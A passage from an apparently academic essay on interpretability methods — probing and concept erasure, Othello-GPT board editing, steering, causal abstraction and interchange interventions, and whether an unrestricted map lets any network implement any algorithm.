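1. Train a linear probe for the property, with weights w.
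2. Remove the part of every activation vector that lies along w: h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

The addition network shows why one round of probing and removal may not be enough. On the inputs 2, 3 and 4, its units hold A = 5, B = 9 and C = 4, and the output copies B. A first probe might read x + y from A. Removing that direction sets A to 0 and leaves the output at 9. A second probe can still read x + y as B − C. Removing the direction (0, 1, −1) replaces B and C with their average, so the output falls to 6.5. The output depends on the x + y included in B but not on the separate copy in A.

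The example also shows that the method can remove more than its target. B now holds (x + y)/2 + z, which is still correlated with x + y, so the procedure would go on to remove that too, along with everything the layer held about z. Elazar and colleagues used two controls for such damage. They removed the same number of random directions, and they gave the erased labels back to the model, with some retraining, to see whether its performance recovered.

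They studied BERT, the 2018 language model from the previous section. BERT's last layer predicted about 94% of the words correctly when those words were visible in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Words correct after erasing the property | Words correct after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (broad classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
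| Kind of named thing | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure (0.085). This is weak evidence, because the study covered only six properties and erasing some of them required removing far more dimensions than erasing others. Erasing grammatical relations required removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. This reduced word prediction accuracy to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also reduced it to 12%.

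An average drop in accuracy can also hide large differences between kinds of words. When BERT had to predict hidden words from their context, erasing part-of-speech information reduced its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence, the erasure led it to replace "and" with "rotate".

BERT may still use phrase boundaries, because the results in the table are for the last layer, where the information may already have been used. When the team hid the words, erasing phrase boundaries from layers around the middle of the network had some effect on prediction. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. After the team erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual, so those layers had evidently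 recovered much of the information.

Erasing a property can show that a model's output depends on the erased information, but not that the model uses that information as a representation of the property. A more informative test is to change the encoded value and check whether the output changes as it should. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applies this test to relative clauses and their effect on grammatical agreement. The best-known example involves a board game.

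### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves such as F5, D6, C3, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the model learned to predict mostly legal moves, and probes on its activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

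Goldstein and Levinstein explain that this was not enough because a probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and then compute the board using rules it had learned during its own training. The worry was serious because these probes had hidden units.

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until the probe read a different board. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has. If a row contains one of the player's discs, then one of the opponent's, then an empty square, the player can move to the empty square. If an edit turns the opponent's disc into the player's, a model that uses the board should stop predicting that move unless another line makes it legal. The predicted moves did change to fit the edited boards, even boards that no legal game could produce. If the probe had merely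 reconstructed the board from the list of moves, the edits would not have controlled the model's predictions in this way.

Linear probes had done much worse with the labels "black" and "white", which seemed to be evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move.

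A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black if m and t are equal, and white if they differ. If the network stores m and t along separate directions, a linear probe for colour has to find numbers a, b and k such that a·m + b·t + k is positive for black discs and negative for white ones:

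- black discs: a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, which add up to 2k > 0
- white discs: a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which add up to 2k < 0

No k can satisfy both. A probe with hidden units can combine m and t nonlinearly, so it can still recover the colour. A linear probe for "mine" only has to read m.

The labels "mine" and "yours" also suit the model's task, because they make the rule for legal moves the same on every turn. Nanda and colleagues could change the predicted moves just by adding to the activations along the new directions. The network did have a linear code for the board, but the earlier linear probes had failed because of the labels people chose for them.

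### What a truth probe reads and what changes the answer

Othello has exact rules, so researchers know what each edit should do. Connecting a probe's reading with behaviour is harder in a general-purpose model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer incorrectly and gave it factual statements to label "True" or "False". Using the model's activations, the probe ranked a true statement above a false one 98% of the time.

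A sparse autoencoder split the activations into 16,384 features. These were ranked once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how much a tiny change in the feature would shift the model between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

The team then removed features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. In five repetitions with 23 shared features, the averages were 10.5% for shared features, 5.9% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading more than removing the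 shared ones did.

The second ranking measures how much a tiny change to each feature matters, which doesn't reliably predict what happens when the feature is removed. When the team removed the top 16 features on this ranking without regard to the probe, only 5% of answers flipped. The ranking is therefore a poor measure of use, and it doesn't establish that the probe reads one set of features and the model uses another.

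The first ranking is flawed because it ignores how active a feature is. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 with the probe and an activity of 0.1 would add 0.09 to the reading, while a lower-ranked feature with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 would add 1.5. When the team chose 16 features by combining alignment with activity, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, close to the 18.1% flipped by removing the probe's whole direction.

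So the model uses at least some of what this probe reads. The experiment is stronger evidence that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features matter. It doesn't establish what the shared features represent. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and made the answers less accurate. The features might track whether a statement is true, or only make the model more likely to answer "True". These results come from one layer of one model.

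### When pushing along a direction fails

Instead of removing a direction, researchers can add a multiple of it to the activations, which they call steering. This works well for the language in which a model writes. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked in seven models for the direction that best separated activations on sentences in two languages, and then applied

h′ = h + α × Δ × d

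where d is the direction, Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it and α is the strength of the push. In layer 18 of a small model, Qwen 3.5-2B, a push from English towards Chinese with α = 5 made 99.4% of the characters in the output Chinese. A random push of the same length gave 2.7%.

The later layers clearly respond to this direction. But with α = 5, the push is five times as long as the average distance between English and Chinese, so the result doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to set its output language. The effect also depends on the layer. In Qwen 3.5-2B, the push towards Chinese had little effect in early layers and was less effective around layer 12 than in the layers nearby. It worked best from layer 17 onwards, though strong pushes at the final layer often made the text repetitive. A researcher who tried only one layer could easily have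 concluded that the direction had little influence.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a case where steering failed. They used questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In each of eight models, a linear probe trained only on ordinary questions recovered the answer the story supported in at least 96.9% of cases. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

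In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, a direction in the activations distinguished questions like "does X cause Y?" from the reverse, "does Y cause X?". Erasing it removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions, whereas erasing a random direction removed essentially none. The predictions therefore seem to depend on this direction. Yet pushing activations along it improved the accuracy of the yes-or-no answers by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the whole activation vector with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers.

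These results contradict each other less than they appear to. Ding and Zhang measured the effect of erasing on 30 pairs of ordinary questions but tested steering on questions that contradict common sense, where something else in the model may override the direction. They also worked at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, which leaves little later computation for steering to affect. Replacing the whole vector so close to the output may have copied the other question's answer, which would reveal little about how the model gets from causes to answers. Ding and Zhang say that their test was too small to rule out an effect of steering.

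Steering along a probe's weights can also have less effect than expected, because the weights are designed for reading. In the addition network, the shortest push along (0, 1, −1) that raises the reading of x + y from 5 to 6 adds 0.5 to B and subtracts 0.5 from C, so the output rises from 9 to 9.5. If x + y had really increased by 1, B would have risen by 1, C would have stayed the same and the output would have been 10. The push has half the expected effect even though the network fully uses the sum.

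### Unused, or unused in the task tested?

Ding and Zhang also changed how the model had to answer. Asked whether one thing caused another, Qwen2.5-7B was right on 26.3% of the questions that contradicted common sense. When it had to choose between an arrow from X to Y and the reverse, it was right on 98.8%. The yes-or-no answers alone would have been very misleading about what the model could use, though this doesn't prove that the model used the direction the probe found when it answered in the second format.

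*Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* describes experiments by Freedman and colleagues in which monkeys sorted moving patterns into categories and responded with their arms instead of their eyes. The researchers silenced the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) and found that it had a causal role in evaluating the patterns.

Some representations might never affect any decision an experimenter can observe. In *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, Brooke-Wilson (2019) gives the example of early vision, which may represent the size of an object's image before the brain corrects for distance. Later stages could depend on this representation even if a person can't use it to answer a question.

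Brooke-Wilson also warns about the opposite error, crediting a system with a representation it lacks. Suppose people judge how heavy objects are from whether they look rocky or papery. A decoder could read the weight from their brain activity, and that activity could affect their judgements, even if the visual system represents only texture. Brooke-Wilson therefore recommends looking at how a supposed representation relates to others. If the brain represents an object's weight, that should also affect what the person expects to happen when the object lands on a pillow. Othello-GPT does well by a similar standard, since changing one disc altered its predictions as the rules of the game require.

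Whether an unused state still represents something depends partly on the theory of content. A single negative result is stronger evidence against representation under Harding's criteria, which tie a representation to a task, than under Yetman's, which do not.

The case for calling a state unused is strongest for unit A of the addition network, because its outgoing weight is zero and it can't affect the output for any input. Researchers can rarely say this about part of a large model. The experiments on phrase boundaries in BERT support a narrower claim, that the last layer can predict words without a linearly readable record of those boundaries.

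## How does causal abstraction test a claimed causal role?

If removing a unit harms the output, the network uses that unit, but the unit could hold a partial sum, a running count or something that has no name. Causal abstraction tests claims about how several states depend on one another, such as the claim that a network adds x and y and then adds z. A researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small causal model, decides which parts of the network correspond to its variables, and checks whether intervening on those parts has the same effects as intervening on the variables.

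### Two models and a translation

A *causal model* is a set of variables with a rule for each one that gives its value, usually from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model with a variable for every unit. An algorithm can be one too. Psychologists have given children and chimpanzees versions of the following puzzle: is the first pair of objects alike exactly when the second pair is alike? If the objects are a, b, c and d, the obvious algorithm has three rules:

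- P is "alike" if a = b, and otherwise "unlike".
- Q is "alike" if c = d, and otherwise "unlike".
- The answer is "yes" if P = Q, and otherwise "no".

A *hard intervention* replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. For example, we can set P to "unlike" even though a and b are the same. P then no longer depends on a and b, but the answer still depends on P.

Comparing a detailed model L with a simple model H takes two translations. One, τ, turns states of L into states of H, and the other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

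τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes two procedures that must give the same result. We can intervene on the detailed model, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the simple model. In one of the paper's examples, a campaign can show two advertisements to 99 voters. The detailed model has a variable for each vote, while the simple one has only the totals for three groups of 33 and the winner. The simple model has to give the same probabilities for the totals as we would get by running the detailed model and adding up the votes. But if we force voter 3 to vote yes, no intervention on the totals obviously matches, since that voter's group could have any total from 1 to 33. The example therefore allows interventions only on the advertisements.

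Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation, which other researchers proposed in 2017, is too permissive. One reason is that people can choose ω, which translates interventions, separately from τ, which translates states, and a convenient choice can hide important differences between the models. In their stricter relation, *constructive abstraction*, each variable of the simple model has its own set of variables in the detailed model, and these sets do not overlap. τ then determines ω. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction, and it is the one researchers usually apply to neural networks.

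### A network that compares two pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* includes a small network for the puzzle about pairs, in which each object is a 0 or a 1. Its first layer has two units for each pair:

- E₁ = ReLU(a − b) and E₂ = ReLU(b − a)
- F₁ = ReLU(c − d) and F₂ = ReLU(d − c)

ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. At most one of E₁ and E₂ can be above 0, so their sum, s, is the absolute difference between a and b. Similarly, the sum of F₁ and F₂, t, is the absolute difference between c and d. The rest of the network computes

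output = ReLU(|s − t| − 0.99(s + t))

where 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no".

The alignment map matches P with the two E units and Q with the two F units. Each variable is "alike" if both of its units are 0 and "unlike" if one of them is above 0.

On the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the E units hold 0 and 0, and the F units hold 1 and 0. So s is 0, t is 1 and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no". On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the E units hold 1 and 0. An interchange intervention copies those two values into the run on 1, 1, 1, 0, which is called the *base* input; 1, 0, 0, 0 is the *source*. This makes s equal to 1, so the output is ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, or "yes". The algorithm predicts the same change, because P becomes "unlike" and Q was already "unlike".

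This swap has 256 combinations of base and source, but s and t always end up as 0 or 1, so checking four cases is enough.

| s | t | Network's output | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

The same four cases cover swaps of the F units and swaps of both pairs at once, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

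The new values should come from real runs. Suppose a researcher sets both E units to 3, which no input could do, because a − b and b − a can't both be positive. If c and d are alike, the output is 6 − 5.94 = 0.06, or "no". Whether this matches the algorithm's prediction depends on whether two 3s count as "alike" or "unlike", which the network's normal behaviour doesn't determine. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) leaves the alignment map undefined for activations that no input produces.

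When the match is not perfect, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

For the map above, the IIA is 100%. If someone matched P with E₁ alone, the swap would miss the cases in which b is larger than a, and the network would agree with the algorithm in 176 of the 256 swaps, or 69%. Even swapping an idle unit would give an IIA of 50%, because half of the sources have the same value of P as the base, so an IIA means little without a baseline.

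### Why the units may be the wrong parts to swap

Training rarely produces a network with a separate set of units for each variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and checks whether both are 1:

- H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
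- H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
- output = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8, where anything above 0 means "true"

The natural algorithm stores p and q separately and then combines them. We can test whether H₁ stores p by using p = 0 and q = 1 as the base input, where the units hold −0.34 and 0.94. In the source input, p and q are both 1, and the units hold 0.60 and 1.28. If H₁ stores p, copying its value from the source into the base should change the answer to "true", but the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

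The network does keep p and q apart, but not in single units. Its weights rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees, so that measuring along the direction d = (0.94, 0.34) gives p, and measuring along (−0.34, 0.94) gives q. A *distributed* interchange intervention swaps only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction:

h′ = h_base + (d · (h_source − h_base)) d

Here, h′ is (0.60, 1.28) and the output is 0.08, or "true". When we swap along these directions instead of by unit, the network matches the algorithm every time.

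Changing coordinates can also change the test's result for the addition network, where A = x + y has no effect, B = x + y + z is the output and C = z. Swapping A gave no evidence that the network adds x and y first. But we can also describe the hidden layer by B − C, which equals x + y, and C, which equals z. The output is then (B − C) + C, as the two-step algorithm requires. With 2, 3, 4 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, we set B − C to its source value, 9, and keep C at 4. This makes B, and therefore the output, 13. The algorithm predicts that output too, whereas swapping A left the output at 9.

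Under this map, the addition network adds x and y and then adds z. One may doubt that it does so in any interesting sense, since B receives all three digits at once. The test still rules out some algorithms. The network can't be adding y and z first, because its hidden layer doesn't record y separately from x.

This change of coordinates is linear, but it is not a rotation, because the directions that give B − C and C are not at right angles. In fact, no rotation of the three units makes the addition network match the two-step algorithm. The answer therefore depends on which maps we allow, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defines implementing an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps. (If every map is permitted, the test excludes almost nothing.)

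Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove that any reversible change of coordinates within the set of activations for one variable preserves every constructive abstraction built on those sets. Mixing activations from different sets breaks at least one of these abstractions. For example, suppose two binary units, X₁ and X₂, belong to different sets, and we recode them as Y₁, which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise, and Y₂, which equals X₂. Setting X₁ to 0 now requires copying Y₂ into Y₁ instead of giving one unit a fixed value. So a researcher has to find the right subspace for each variable but can use any axes within it.

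### Learning where to intervene

In a layer with thousands of dimensions, nobody can guess the right subspace. Distributed alignment search finds one by training. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this kind of strategy "what-then-where", since researchers choose the algorithm before looking for it in the network. There are four steps:

1. Write down an algorithm, and choose a layer and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy.
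2. Collect base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out what the output should be after each swap.
3. Rotate the layer's activations, swap the chosen dimensions, rotate back and let the network finish. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the outputs are as close as possible to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Calculate the IIA.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the puzzle about pairs, representing each object as a random vector. It learned to answer perfectly, even for objects not seen in training. They then tested three algorithms. All three also solve the puzzle perfectly, so the network's answers alone could not distinguish them. The table gives the best scores in the first layer.

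| What the algorithm stores before the last step | IIA with a learned rotation | IIA with the best groups of units |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is alike | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair is alike | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The network evidently compares the objects within each pair by the first layer, but swapping only whole units would have produced a much weaker match. In the third layer, the score for storing both comparisons was at most 0.53, presumably because the network had already combined them.

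These scores come from the same swaps that the researchers used to train the rotation, so they could partly reflect overfitting. Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks to see how much it could find by chance. The IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Large layers contain so many directions that some will produce the desired outputs by accident. Even in a trained network, a swap can have the predicted effect through a route that the network doesn't normally use.

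### Price limits in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied an extended version of the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. This version also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if a price lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms:

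| What the algorithm stores | Highest IIA | Typical IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits together | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The algorithms in the top two rows are compatible, because the one that stores only the lower comparison makes the upper comparison in its last step. Both score much higher than a random rotation, while the other two score only slightly higher. Without the random rotation for comparison, 0.72 might have looked like fairly good support for an algorithm that Alpaca probably doesn't use.

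The best evidence that the search found something real is that its results carried over to new prompts. When the team learned a rotation with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 and tested it with 2.51 and 5.51, the highest IIA was 0.95. When they changed the required answers from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False", the highest IIA was 0.83. In an untrained model of the same size, the best score was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always guessing the most common answer, and it fell to zero on the new prompts.

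A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. Wu and colleagues point out that the search might miss a variable that the network stores in a highly nonlinear way, and that the right algorithm may be one nobody has thought to test.

### How activations inherit their content

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests that if a network matches an algorithm, its activations also mean what the algorithm's variables mean, provided that the inputs and outputs already have content. Suppose that a, b, c and d stand for objects and the output stands for "yes" or "no". P's place between the objects and the answer then makes it represent whether the first pair is alike. The E units play the role of P in the network, so they inherit its content. In a rotated network, a subspace inherits the content, rather than any group of units.

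The E units inherit less content than a probe could read from them. They hold 1 and 0 when a is larger than b, and 0 and 1 when b is larger, so a probe could tell which is larger. But the later layers only add the E units together, so swapping one pattern for the other never changes the output. The alignment map translates both patterns as "unlike", so the inherited content doesn't include which object is larger.

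An experiment by Geiger, Wu and colleagues shows that inheritance can go wrong even when the match is perfect. They used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" or "car" in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". Their algorithm had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "taxi" entails "car". In layer 9, they found a subspace that matched this variable with an IIA of 1.00, so it seemed to represent entailment.

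They then searched inside that subspace and found a smaller part that matched the identity of the first sentence's word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that the subspace recorded the two words, not the relation between them. Such a record passes the test for entailment because swapping both words also swaps their relation. The same problem arises in the small network for pairs, where copying the inputs a and b from another run would pass every test for P even though the network has not yet compared them. When the team searched inside the subspace that their trained network used to compare the first pair, they could not find the identity of the first object (the IIA was about 0.51). The claim that this network represents sameness is therefore much better supported than the claim that BERT represents entailment. A perfect score shows that the activations can play a variable's role,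 but the researcher still has to check whether a more detailed algorithm also fits them.

### Errors and approximate matches

Most trained networks match a simple algorithm only approximately. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses this to explain misrepresentation. Suppose two unlike objects put a network into the state it normally enters for a pair that is alike, so it gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say that the network has misrepresented the objects as alike. When it makes this error, the network departs from an algorithm it otherwise follows.

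The small network for pairs also makes errors on larger numbers. On the input 200, 0, 1, 0, both pairs are unlike, so the answer should be "yes". But s is 200 and t is 1, so the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, which means "no". This happens only when one difference is more than 199 times the other. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 200, the network is wrong on 1,600 of about 1.6 billion inputs.

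These errors would barely lower an average such as IIA. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead measures the largest discrepancy, which suits cases where a single failure would be serious. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a detailed model that approximately matches a simple one is similar to another detailed model that matches the simple one exactly. We can then think of a faulty network as a distorted version of one that follows the algorithm perfectly.

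Interchange interventions can also help locate an error. On the input 200, 0, 1, 0, the F units hold 1 and 0. These values normally mean "unlike", which is true of the second pair. If we copy them into a run where the first pair differs by 5, the network correctly answers "yes". So it seems that the F units represent the pair correctly and the mistake arises later, when the network combines the two differences. If the first layer had instead lost the small difference, leaving both F units at 0, the F units would misrepresent the pair as alike.

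This account of error assumes that the right algorithm is the network's target, or at least the standard we should judge it by. But another algorithm, which answers "no" if one difference is more than 199 times the other and "yes" otherwise, matches the network exactly, and by that standard the network has never made a mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that, strictly speaking, a faulty network implements the algorithm that reproduces its faults. Wu and colleagues likewise note that IIA can reach 100% for a model that makes mistakes, as long as the algorithm makes the same ones.

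The intended algorithm may still be preferable if it is simpler, if the larger system tends to correct departures from it, or if it better predicts what the network will do in new cases. Prediction is a good reason in some cases. Jing Huang and colleagues found that locating an algorithm's variables in a model helped predict how well the model would do on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

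In the small network, though, the rival algorithm predicts the output better. On the new input 400, 0, 2, 0, the intended algorithm predicts "yes" and the rival predicts "no". The network outputs 0.02, which matches the rival's prediction. The intended algorithm is only slightly simpler. A better reason for calling the network's answer a mistake is that somebody designed the network to compare pairs, which is a fact about its history, not its activations.

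In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) respond to imperfect matches by using several simple algorithms, with the input determining which one applies. On two toy tasks, this described the language model GPT-2 small more accurately than a single algorithm did. But each added algorithm can turn some of the model's apparent errors into correct steps of a different procedure, so a researcher who keeps adding algorithms until the match is perfect will have no errors left to explain.

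## Does a network implement every algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted?

A match between a network and an algorithm becomes too easy to find if we keep adding algorithms until one fits, or if we loosen the alignment map between the two. Philosophers faced the second problem decades ago, when they argued about whether a rock could run a program.

### A rock, a clock and a dial

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings keep affecting it slightly. Call its state in the first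 minute s₁, in the second s₂, and so on. If we map s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ to A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ to B, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for any other sequence. John Searle made a similar claim a few years later; according to Shagrir, he argued that a wall implements the word processor WordStar.

If implementing the right program were enough to have a mind, and any mapping counted as implementation, a rock would have one. Putnam concluded that a theory of mind can't rest on computation.

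Chalmers replied that this mapping covers only what the rock happened to do, whereas an implementation must also follow the automaton's rules in situations that didn't occur. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in neither A nor B. And if the automaton has other states, C and D, that it didn't enter during those seven minutes, the mapping doesn't specify what the rock would do in them.

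Chalmers went on to show that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which ticks reliably whatever the conditions around it, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. When the dial is at 1, let the clock's successive states stand for A, B, A, B and so on. When it is at 2, let them stand for C, D and whatever follows. With this mapping, if the system had been in C, it would have gone on to D. Anything with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input.

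Chalmers's remedy was to require structure as well. As *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* summarises it, the automaton's state must be a list of components, each component must have its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what would have happened and defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of a program's run, meaning the states the program actually goes through.

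Causal abstraction requires a neural network to meet both of Chalmers's conditions, regardless of who is right about rocks. Interchange interventions test what the network would have done if some of its activations had been different, and a constructive abstraction assigns each variable in the algorithm its own set of units.

### How a free map can match any algorithm

These demands are not enough if researchers may first recode each layer's activations in any reversible way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The theorem makes five assumptions:

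1. One can list the possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts, for example.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
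5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

A toy network shows how the proof works. Its input is a digit n, and its hidden layer has two units, U = n and V = 0. The output copies U, so the network repeats the digit. A roundabout algorithm for the same task sets r to 1 if n is odd and 0 if n is even, then adds r to the largest even number not above n. For 7, this gives 6 + 1. If we run the algorithm on 6 but take r from a run on 3, it also gives 6 + 1 = 7.

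Nothing in the network computes whether a digit is odd, but we can still give the activations for each digit n the two-part code (n, n). The first part can stand for r because the digit determines whether it is odd. Swapping the first part from a run on 3 into a run on 6 gives the code (3, 6). No input produces this code, so we can choose which activations it stands for, and we choose U = 7 and V = 36. The network copies U and outputs 7, which is the output the algorithm requires. For every other mixed code (m, n), we can likewise set U to the algorithm's answer and V to 10m + n, which keeps the codes distinct. All 100 swaps then give the correct output.

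The proof constructs a suitable map for any network that meets the assumptions. Because no two inputs share the same activations, the map can give each activation vector a code in which every number identifies the input. Swapping numbers between codes creates new codes, and the map pairs each one with unused activations that lead to the required answer. There are always enough unused activations, because the codes form a list and there are more real numbers than any list can contain.

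The map has done nearly all the work here. The network copied the 7, but the map supplied it.

Even if the map is unrestricted, we can rule out some algorithms when a network discards information. The addition network from the previous section can't be adding y and z first, because its hidden layer doesn't record y separately from x. The inputs 2, 3, 4 and 3, 2, 4 produce the same activations in that layer, which violates the second assumption and means no recoding can tell them apart.

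This exception is less likely to apply to language models. Sutter and colleagues also proved that an untrained transformer, the usual kind of language model, almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct. But both proofs assume infinitely precise activations, which no computer can store.

### High scores from untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore used reversible neural networks as maps and trained them the way distributed alignment search trains a rotation. They tried this on the puzzle about pairs from the previous section.

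They also tried it on Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm stores whether the first or second name is repeated, then outputs the other.

| Network and algorithm | Does the network solve the task? | IIA with a flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs; stores one or both comparisons | yes | close to 1 in every layer |
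| Trained on pairs; stores the first object | yes | about 0.5 |
| Untrained, on pairs; stores both comparisons | no | over 0.8 |
| Untrained Pythia, every size tested | no | 1 |
| Trained Pythia, two smallest sizes | no | lower than before training |

With linear maps, the scores for the comparisons in the pairs network fell sharply in the third layer, as they had in the original experiment by Geiger and colleagues. This drop, which had seemed to show where the network combines the comparisons, disappeared with the flexible map.

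The last three rows of the table fall outside the theorem because those networks don't solve their tasks. (The puzzle about pairs also violates the first assumption, since its objects are vectors of continuous numbers.) The toy network helps explain how a map can succeed anyway. Suppose we damage it so that U = 9 − n, which makes every answer wrong. The map can still send the code (3, 6) to U = 7, and each of the other 89 mixed codes to the correct value of U. The remaining ten swaps, in which source and base are the same digit, go wrong because they leave the network in its ordinary state, so the IIA is 90% even though the network's accuracy is zero.

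The map for the first object failed even though the network seemed to have the information that the theorem needs. Sutter and colleagues checked 1,280,000 inputs and found no two with the same activations. The map could fit 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly, but when they gave it 1,280,000, it got no more than 55% of them right. It probably lacked the capacity to learn such a complicated function.

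The network had made that function hard to learn. In the first hidden layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0006 apart, while the closest that disagreed on at least one were 0.011 apart. By the third layer, the distances were about 0.0003 and 0.015. The network was moving inputs closer together when their differences didn't affect its answer. A larger map might still separate them, but the difficulty of doing so is some evidence that the network doesn't rely on the identity of the first object.

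### Would it help to allow only linear maps?

The trick doesn't work on the toy network if the map must be linear. When a linear map swaps a value from a source digit into a base digit, the output changes in proportion to the difference between the two digits. Since 4 and 6 are both even, taking r from a run on 4 must leave the answer for 6 unchanged, so the constant of proportionality must be zero. But then taking r from a run on 3 can't change the 6 to 7.

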